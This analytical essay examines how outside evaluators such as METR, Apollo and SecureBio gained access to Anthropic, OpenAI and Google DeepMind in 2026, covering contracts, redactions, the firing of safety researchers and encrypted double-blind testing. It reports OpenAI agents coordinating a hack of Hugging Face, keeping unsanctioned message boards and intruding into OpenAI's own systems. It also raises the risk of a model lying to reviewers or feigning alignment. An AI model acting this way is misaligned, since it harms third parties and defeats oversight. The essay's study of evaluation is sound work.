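Now suppose the developer can read its private report first and leave quietly if the result is below 0.5. It leaves half the time and gets 0.5, and otherwise stays and gets 0.75 on average. Its expected value from joining is therefore 0.625, so it should be willing to accept a burden of up to 0.125 to join.

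This misleads the public, because the results it sees average 0.75 when the true average is 0.5. Pooling the results would hide the bias further, since readers would see one reassuring average without knowing which developers had dropped out.

The companies in METR's pilot had roughly this option, because they could still leave after METR had prepared their private reports. Nobody outside can tell whether a fifth company did. The four that stayed accepted a report with an uncomfortable conclusion, so the exit did not filter out all the bad news. Secure AI Now regards the silent exit as a constraint of voluntary cooperation, not a flaw in METR's design. That seems right for a first attempt, when METR had no successful example to show a nervous company, but it is a less convincing reason to keep the exit permanently. METR could instead let companies leave only until they see their private reports,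 so they could still back out over access or confidentiality but not over the findings.

### No second joint report so far

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 but, as of late November, had not announced another report on all four developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an exercise for August to October, which appears to have involved only Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives almost the same dates for METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the resulting report covers only that company.

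A joint report protects companies' sensitive evidence as well as their reputations, because METR can attribute a detail to "one of the four" without naming the company. A report about Anthropic alone can't offer that anonymity, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates in November. But the November report also covered a different subject, how quickly a company's research is speeding up. That information is valuable to rivals, so Anthropic might have insisted on the same redactions in a joint report.

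## Anthropic's three tiers of access

In October 2026 Anthropic sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers and put METR in the top one. Only evaluators in the bottom tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had been bargaining with evaluators over this until shortly before the announcement.

### Bargaining over publication

On 5 October, despite Amodei's September pledge, Anthropic, like OpenAI, was still seeking strict control over publication because it feared leaking trade secrets. By 8 October, its talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, one person familiar with them told Reuters.

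Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. So both accounts could be true, but of different evaluators.

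Approval clauses were already common. One contract that Reuters saw can require an evaluator to get the developer's consent before publishing confidential information. Technology companies ask the same of most contractors, but an evaluator is more likely to learn something the public needs to know.

It isn't clear why Anthropic moved. The Reuters story came out the following week, so it can't have been the cause, although the reporters' questions might have contributed. Amodei's promise had also made a veto embarrassing, and the evaluators had their own terms.

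### The evaluators' minimum terms

Evaluators also have conditions for joining. An evaluator that signs a report after the developer has edited the findings risks its reputation, and without that reputation its reports are worth little. In September, evaluators published an open letter with their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

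METR published its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. According to Reuters, METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. These terms would allow redactions as long as the evaluator could tell readers about them.

Refusing is a credible threat only if the evaluator can walk away and the developer can't easily replace it. METR can walk away more easily than most. In August 2026 it reported having raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it can't study a company from the inside without the company's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

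The open letter could make an evaluator harder to replace. If every competent evaluator insisted on the same minimum, a developer could not switch to a less demanding one, but the letter does not stop evaluators from accepting less.

### What each tier offers

Anthropic announced the tiers on 15 October:

| Tier | Work and access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
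| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Access close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

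Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports four conditions that Anthropic set out for evaluating frontier models. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned (to have the goals its developer intended). They need financial and operational independence, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* gives as examples holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. They also need enough access to examine training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions.

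Only Anthropic can grant the last two, and its first tier doesn't include the freedom to publish. So by the company's own standard, SecureBio's review falls short of a proper external evaluation, however good SecureBio is.

### METR's terms

METR's six embedded employees have Anthropic laptops, office space, and access to internal tools. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

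Customer data, legally privileged information and the details of model architecture remain off limits. Excluding customer data is the easiest to defend. Excluding privileged information is more worrying, because a company can ask its lawyers to run an incident investigation, which may make parts of the record privileged. Architecture can also matter to safety, because evaluators often read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and a new design might do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

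Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. If METR calls a redaction unjustified, readers can assume that the missing passage was damaging, which may hurt Anthropic more than publishing it would have. Readers still have to trust METR, since they can't see the disputed passage.

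How much Anthropic can redact depends on how narrow the categories are, and press accounts differ on this. UA.News lists customer data, privileged material and architecture as information that Anthropic may redact from a report, while Reuters and Infobae describe the same three as information METR can't see. If those three were the only categories, Anthropic would have little to redact. But Infobae adds that Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a category covering all of that would be wide.

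### A menu or a probation period

A *menu of terms* is a set of contracts from which each party chooses the one that suits it. A good menu can reveal what the party offering it can't observe. For example, car insurers let drivers choose between a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one with full cover. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to choose the cheap policy.

Anthropic can't observe how careful an evaluator will be with Anthropic's secrets. Suppose a careful evaluator has a 2% chance of leaking something and a careless one has a 20% chance. Deep access is worth 10 to either of them and shallow access is worth 4. An evaluator with deep access faces a penalty of 50 if it leaks. The careful evaluator expects 9 from deep access (10 minus 2% of 50), so it chooses deep access. The careless one expects 0 from deep access, so it chooses shallow access, which is worth 4. Any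 penalty between 30 and 300 leads to the same choices, so Anthropic doesn't have to judge how careful each evaluator is.

This menu wouldn't penalise critics. A harsh reviewer and a gentle one who were equally careful would both choose deep access.

Anthropic's tiers work differently because Anthropic decides which tier each evaluator gets. SecureBio can't move to the third tier by offering to pay a larger penalty if it leaks. The arrangement is closer to probation, with Anthropic watching how an evaluator behaves before deciding whether to trust it further. That can reveal how discreet the evaluator is, but Anthropic also sees the evaluator's conclusions and could reward it for those instead.

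The approval rule is also odd if it is meant to protect secrets. First-tier evaluators see the least and so have the least to leak, yet only they need permission to publish. Anthropic explains that newcomers are still learning how its models work, and they may well make more mistakes. A review of biological weapons risks could also contain details that would help an attacker. But a right to comment would deal with the mistakes and a right to redact would deal with the dangerous details, whereas a veto also lets Anthropic suppress a conclusion.

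METR is the only evaluator known to have been promoted. Its published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go back to October 2025, so it took about a year to reach the top tier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were working under the older terms as late as 20 October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, and they could work only from the company's internal risk report. They reported no redactions or changed conclusions, and expected different terms in future.

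SecureBio's position is more awkward because it needs Anthropic's approval for a review of Anthropic's own report just before Anthropic considers whether to promote SecureBio. Even an honest reviewer might drop a borderline criticism under that pressure. Anthropic could reduce the pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion before a review starts and limiting them to matters such as security and factual accuracy. It could also set a date on which its right of approval expires.

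### Whether criticism cost METR its access

METR's older reviews are the best available evidence on whether Anthropic punishes critics. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that there was little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 causing a catastrophe by sabotaging the work of Anthropic or others, and judged Anthropic's redactions reasonable. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them. Private criticism improved the risk report but left less criticism for the public to read.

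The harshest review came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support this claim.

Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

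Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It also pointed out that following up only with those who gave worrying answers could bias the result, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research.

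Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it allowed publication without redactions. METR published two versions of the review, one that assessed the risk report as it stood and one that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see which criticisms the corrections had removed. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use, because outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared.

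METR's access grew after it criticised Anthropic. It began a detailed study of Anthropic's research in August, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and got its desks in October.

But METR had never told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous. It agreed with the company's main conclusion in October 2025 and again in May. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, sums up the October 2026 review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. METR is also better protected than a small biosecurity nonprofit would be, because it is the best-known evaluator and dropping it would attract attention.

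On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came closer to a real disagreement with Anthropic. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, writing that Anthropic appeared to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

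Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's work that day in a post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. This was a better response than most critics get, but it came too soon to show how Anthropic will treat METR in the long run.

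### What Anthropic removed in November

On the same day, METR published the results of its study of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express reported that METR estimated Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic let METR publish these findings, although they were awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

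Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

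McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speedup would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a serious argument, but it could justify withholding nearly all the useful evidence in a study of what makes AI research faster, because nearly all of that evidence could also help a rival speed up its research.

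These redactions don't show how the third tier works in practice. McCandlish said the project began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, and the project's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic might have redacted less of the evidence under the narrower categories of 15 October, unless those categories include training and computing power.

As of 5 November, METR had not published a report from its embedded team. It told Reuters that the report would describe the scope of the work, the access it had and any other limitations.

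### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own tests. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of examined practice. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing and regards it as a pilot.

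A defender of the arrangement could reply that auditors don't read everything. Suppose METR checks a random 10% of Anthropic's incident records. If the company has labelled one serious incident as trivial, METR has a 10% chance of finding it, but if it has mislabelled ten, METR has a 65% chance of finding at least one. A small team can therefore uncover repeated concealment, though it will probably miss a single case.

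A low detection rate would weaken the honesty condition. With the forum model's illustrative values, evaluators who catch 10% of cheating would need a penalty above 11.25 to deter it, but honest developers stay only if the penalty is below 4.67. No penalty can both deter cheating and keep honest developers unless evaluators catch at least about 16% of cheating.

Random checks also can't find an incident that nobody recorded. To find such incidents, METR needs employees who will talk, which makes private interviews especially valuable to a small team.

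Krell's test is whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. METR took 11 weeks to study one subject, the speed of Anthropic's research. At that pace, a team studying one subject at a time would cover four or five a year.

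## OpenAI, from an incident review to agreed assessments

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. Two months later it signed agreements with four evaluators. None of the agreements provides that level of access, but they go further than the contracts OpenAI was using a year earlier.

### The standard contract

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test models before release. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing. Evaluators also had to keep the contract's terms confidential.

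Confidential information included the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the planned publication date, and any work the evaluator had done using that model. This restriction was modest for a model about to go on sale, because the evaluator could wait for the launch, but much bigger for a model that OpenAI used only internally. In one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

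OpenAI said it reviewed evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it cited reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that had passed this review. It offered to pay every evaluator, though some declined, and never made payment depend on the results. It also gave some evaluators versions of models without safeguards, or let them read a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI was already fairly generous with access to its models, but it kept control of what the public could learn from it.

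### Six days on site

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test, coordinated a hack of Hugging Face. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. They describe the arrangement in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

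The two sides agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is reasonable, although a "yes" would move some of the blame away from the model.

OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans for fixing the problem. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. Even an accurate account of the attack could therefore leave readers knowing little about how well OpenAI had managed the risk.

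The visit was planned for two days. OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how it had built the dataset, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. In their second draft, they pointed out that the data was still incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August. OpenAI only then provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

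The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, so a review that had ended on schedule would have used less than a quarter of them. The selection method also mattered, because a search for known signs of an intrusion tends to find the agents whose misbehaviour the company already understands.

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back, since the original plan did not require it. It also had an incentive to do so, because a report with complaints about missing evidence would have helped its reputation less.

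Even the full dataset was hard to check. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved. Many transcripts were extremely long, so the team relied on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledged that it might not have noticed if they had lied. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

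### How future invitations shaped the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR certified that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, apart from what the text noted.

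METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. It also disclosed in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. This worry affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though METR stood by its substantive conclusions.

In this case, the need for developers to join voluntarily affected the content of a report. A developer that has just had an incident will look at what happened to the last company that invited reviewers. If that company's report was very damaging, the developer may decide to keep its own investigation in-house. An evaluator that wants more invitations therefore has a reason to soften the current report, even if the developer being reviewed never asks it to.

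For example, suppose a review is worth 10 to a developer in credibility. With a blunt report, the developer would lose 18 if the incident turns out to be serious and 4 if it turns out to be minor. If it thinks both are equally likely, it expects to lose 11, so it doesn't invite reviewers. If reviewers soften their reports on serious incidents so that the developer would lose only 14, the expected loss falls to 9 and the developer invites them. The public gets a report it would not otherwise have had, but a milder one than the facts justify.

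Softening can also defeat its purpose. If readers notice the softening and the review is then worth only 8 in credibility, the developer is again better off refusing.

METR had made a similar admission in May about its relationships with the four companies in its joint assessment. In August it was also thinking about developers that might need a review in future. Because METR disclosed this, readers can discount the report somewhat, but they can't tell which sentences to discount. Evaluators could limit the problem by deciding on a report's format, including how it will rate severity, before they see any evidence. Air accident investigators face less of this problem because the law lets them investigate without being invited.

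### A stricter deal the same summer

From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI was also running a pilot review of the system that monitors its agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. That seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement to Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. OpenAI also told Reuters that redacting confidential information is its standard practice.

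The subject may explain some of the difference, since a detailed account of holes in a monitoring system could help an attacker or an agent get past it. Public attention probably mattered too. The Hugging Face attack was widely known, so a secretive review would have looked bad, whereas OpenAI would have lost little by refusing to publish anything about the pilot, which few people knew about.

### Three dismissals

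Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face review, and Balesni says he also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

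Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

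The public statements do not establish what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it or whether they had permission. OpenAI has not explained the further breach of trust either, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can raise legitimate concerns and also break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

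### What fear does to the honesty condition

The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with the company, but at least some staff have probably become more cautious, because two colleagues lost their jobs and said OpenAI gave contact with evaluators as the reason.

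Fear of speaking up does the most damage when nobody recorded an incident and evaluators can learn of it only from staff. METR spoke to nine researchers in some depth during the Hugging Face review. If that many employees knew about an unrecorded incident and each independently had a 30% chance of mentioning it, the evaluator would have a 96% chance of hearing about it. If fear cut each employee's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance would fall to 37%.

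In the forum model's terms, fear lowers the probability of catching a developer that cheats. If that probability falls from 0.50 to 0.30, the penalty needed to keep a developer honest rises from 1.02 to 1.88. Fear may also make hiding things easier, because the developer worries less about its own staff. If the cost of hiding also falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the penalty needed rises to 2.08. A voluntary scheme would struggle to impose even a penalty of 1.02.

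OpenAI still needs to be able to punish real leaks, or it would have good reason to give evaluators less access. Vague rules are the worst option for evaluators, because cautious employees will avoid even the conversations the rules permit. A written list of what staff may tell a named evaluator would help, as would a promise that staff can't lose their jobs for sharing what is on it.

### The four agreements

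After the row over the dismissals, OpenAI said it was still committed to embedded evaluators and was finalising contracts. It announced the first four on 16 November. The terms below come mainly from the OpenAI and Apollo announcements quoted by thezvi, with further details from Mother Jones and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| Evaluator | Scope | Length | Access | Publication | Exclusions |
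|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | Claims, models and periods not agreed in advance |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not reported | Other training runs |
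| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved staff | No public results on internal-only models | How test results affect releases |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not reported | Internal models and systems | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not reported |

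Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are more useful than a general claim that a model is safe, because a single clear counterexample would refute some of them. But Apollo can examine only the models and periods covered by the agreement, so it could miss a counterexample outside them.

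OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. It also can't demand that a finding be redacted for that reason alone. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them. These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 contract.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within one run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour in general. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet agreed on its scope.

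Like the old contract, Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, yet the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow the first assessment with about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence release decisions.

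Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means using a model's internals to work out what it is doing. It will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs and improve alignment. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work could make models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI.

### What Apollo can publish from a conversation

Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

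Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI ran a model for two weeks with its monitoring switched off. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this or look for proof in the logs. If OpenAI declines and the logs don't prove it, Apollo can report the refusal but can't publish the engineer's claim.

There is a good argument for this rule. The engineer might have misunderstood what happened, and Apollo would then be publishing a rumour. A formal company statement is better evidence, and OpenAI might have to answer for it in court if it turned out to be false.

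The drawback is that Apollo has to reveal roughly what it heard to ask for an attestation. OpenAI might be able to guess the source because it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who has followed the dismissals may well say nothing. Apollo could help protect its sources by requesting attestations in large batches that also include facts it learned from documents.

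Readers learn less from a refusal if OpenAI often refuses harmless requests too. Suppose Apollo makes 100 requests, of which 20 concern something damaging. If OpenAI declines 12 of those and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, 60% of its refusals concern something damaging. If it declines the same 12 but 40 of the harmless ones, the share falls to 23%, barely above the 20% for all requests. OpenAI could therefore hide bad news by refusing often, so Apollo should publish the number of requests and refusals, with the general subject of each.

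### A retreat or a first step

Critics contrast the agreements with Altman's pledge of continuous, employee-like access. The assessments last only six weeks or four months, and assessors can talk only to staff on an approved list, a restriction employees don't normally face. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main task in Amodei's original proposal.

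Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had watched evaluators bargain for small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already made a public commitment, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He, Korbak and Wang regard the agreements as a retreat and think they make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Mother Jones objected that a company can't be under independent investigation while it has the final say on much of what the investigators examine.

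The agreements also fall short of what researchers recommended before OpenAI signed them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating serious problems. Of the three areas it lists for assessment, OpenAI's agreements cover model alignment fairly well and the monitoring of agents partly, but none focuses on the security controls and permissions that limit what agents can do.

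OpenAI points to the lack of settled standards and argues that each evaluation needs an agreed scope and access that matches it. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that evaluators were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and working in a secure environment on site. OpenAI says it developed the protocols with input from the evaluators.

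The security argument has some merit, because attackers had already stolen one of METR's keys, and a small nonprofit with wide access to OpenAI's systems would be an attractive target. An agreed scope also helps a small team finish its work. The Hugging Face review had only seven questions, and the public still learned a great deal about the attack from it.

But these arguments don't justify every restriction. OpenAI could let evaluators read internal chat on its own devices and premises, as it let the pilot team read internal code. Security is also a poor reason to make the assessments so short, since evaluators who stay longer don't need to take any material off-site.

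The protocols also include a period for responsible disclosure before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked in September for time to fix findings. A delay makes sense for a security hole, which an attacker could use as soon as the report came out. It makes less sense for a finding that OpenAI ignored its own safety policy, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker, and the delay could last until after a model's release.

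ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, while thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to meet than the pledge, since it calls for an independent evaluator without saying how the evaluation should work. California also sued OpenAI that week, alleging 80 incidents of loss of control. The lawsuit gave OpenAI more reason to show that it welcomed scrutiny, but also to worry about what evaluators might put in writing.

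Apollo's terms improve on the 2025 contract, and OpenAI accepted them without any law requiring it to, but the four agreements are a retreat from the pledge, at least for now. This may be partly because Altman got public credit for the pledge in September, before any evaluator had agreed terms, which left OpenAI with less to gain from making concessions in October and November. Evaluators would have more leverage if they withheld public support for such a pledge until they had seen the contract.

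## Testing Gemini without revealing the model or the questions

Anthropic and OpenAI protect their secrets from evaluators mainly through contracts and supervision. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind tried encryption when two outside bodies tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. They ran separate *double-blind evaluations*, in which the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions.

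### Secrets on both sides

Developers rarely hand over weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Evaluators have a similar worry about their questions, because a developer that sees them can train on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this a mutual privacy problem. If *P* is what a party wants to keep private and *R* is what it requires from the other, the problem exists when both of these hold:

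*P*(developer) ∩ *R*(evaluator) ≠ ∅

*P*(evaluator) ∩ *R*(developer) ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. As for the second line, a developer doesn't need to read the questions, but it may want proof that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling material securely. The easiest way to get that proof is to watch the evaluator work.

Usually the evaluator compromises by exposing its questions to the developer. It sends them through the developer's API, the interface that lets outside software query a model, and they reach the developer's computers in plain text. Some developers offer not to keep logs, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether they do this for external evaluations or whether anyone could check. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld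 their fully private puzzles.

The developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the weights, which would keep the evaluator's questions secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Gemini pilot, reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving unencrypted frontier weights for this purpose.

### Why private questions matter

A model that has trained on the questions can score well without being good at the task. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

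Leaked test questions can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 100 dangerous requests. Fifty of the requests, including 10 that got harmful answers, then leak into its training data, and it learns to refuse only those 50. Its failure rate on the test drops to 10%, but it still gives harmful answers to 20% of new dangerous requests.

Test questions can leak into training data without anyone cheating, because an engineer might add old logs to a training set without knowing what is in them. Trask and colleagues cite research that they read as finding strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite a 2026 finding that leaks inflate scores more when more material has leaked and when the model is larger.

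Volkswagen cheated on official emissions tests by fitting cars with software that recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would not need to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. Some questions also have to stay secret for security reasons, because a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may itself contain material that would help an attacker.

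But outsiders can't tell whether a private test measures what its owner claims, and the owner may be selling services to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private while publishing the test's design, including what it measures and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does much the same with the SAT, the American university admissions test, keeping the questions secret but publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

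A developer that can't see the test can't help improve it. After METR's predecessor audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give much of this help by sharing more about its model, without seeing the test. That seems right in principle, although companies have generally been more willing to comment on tests than to share information about their models.

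### What the enclave proves

The Gemini pilot used a *secure enclave*, a protected environment inside a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot see inside. The enclave relies on two features of the chip.

With *encrypted memory*, the chip creates a new key whenever the enclave starts, uses it to scramble everything in working memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. A data centre employee who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

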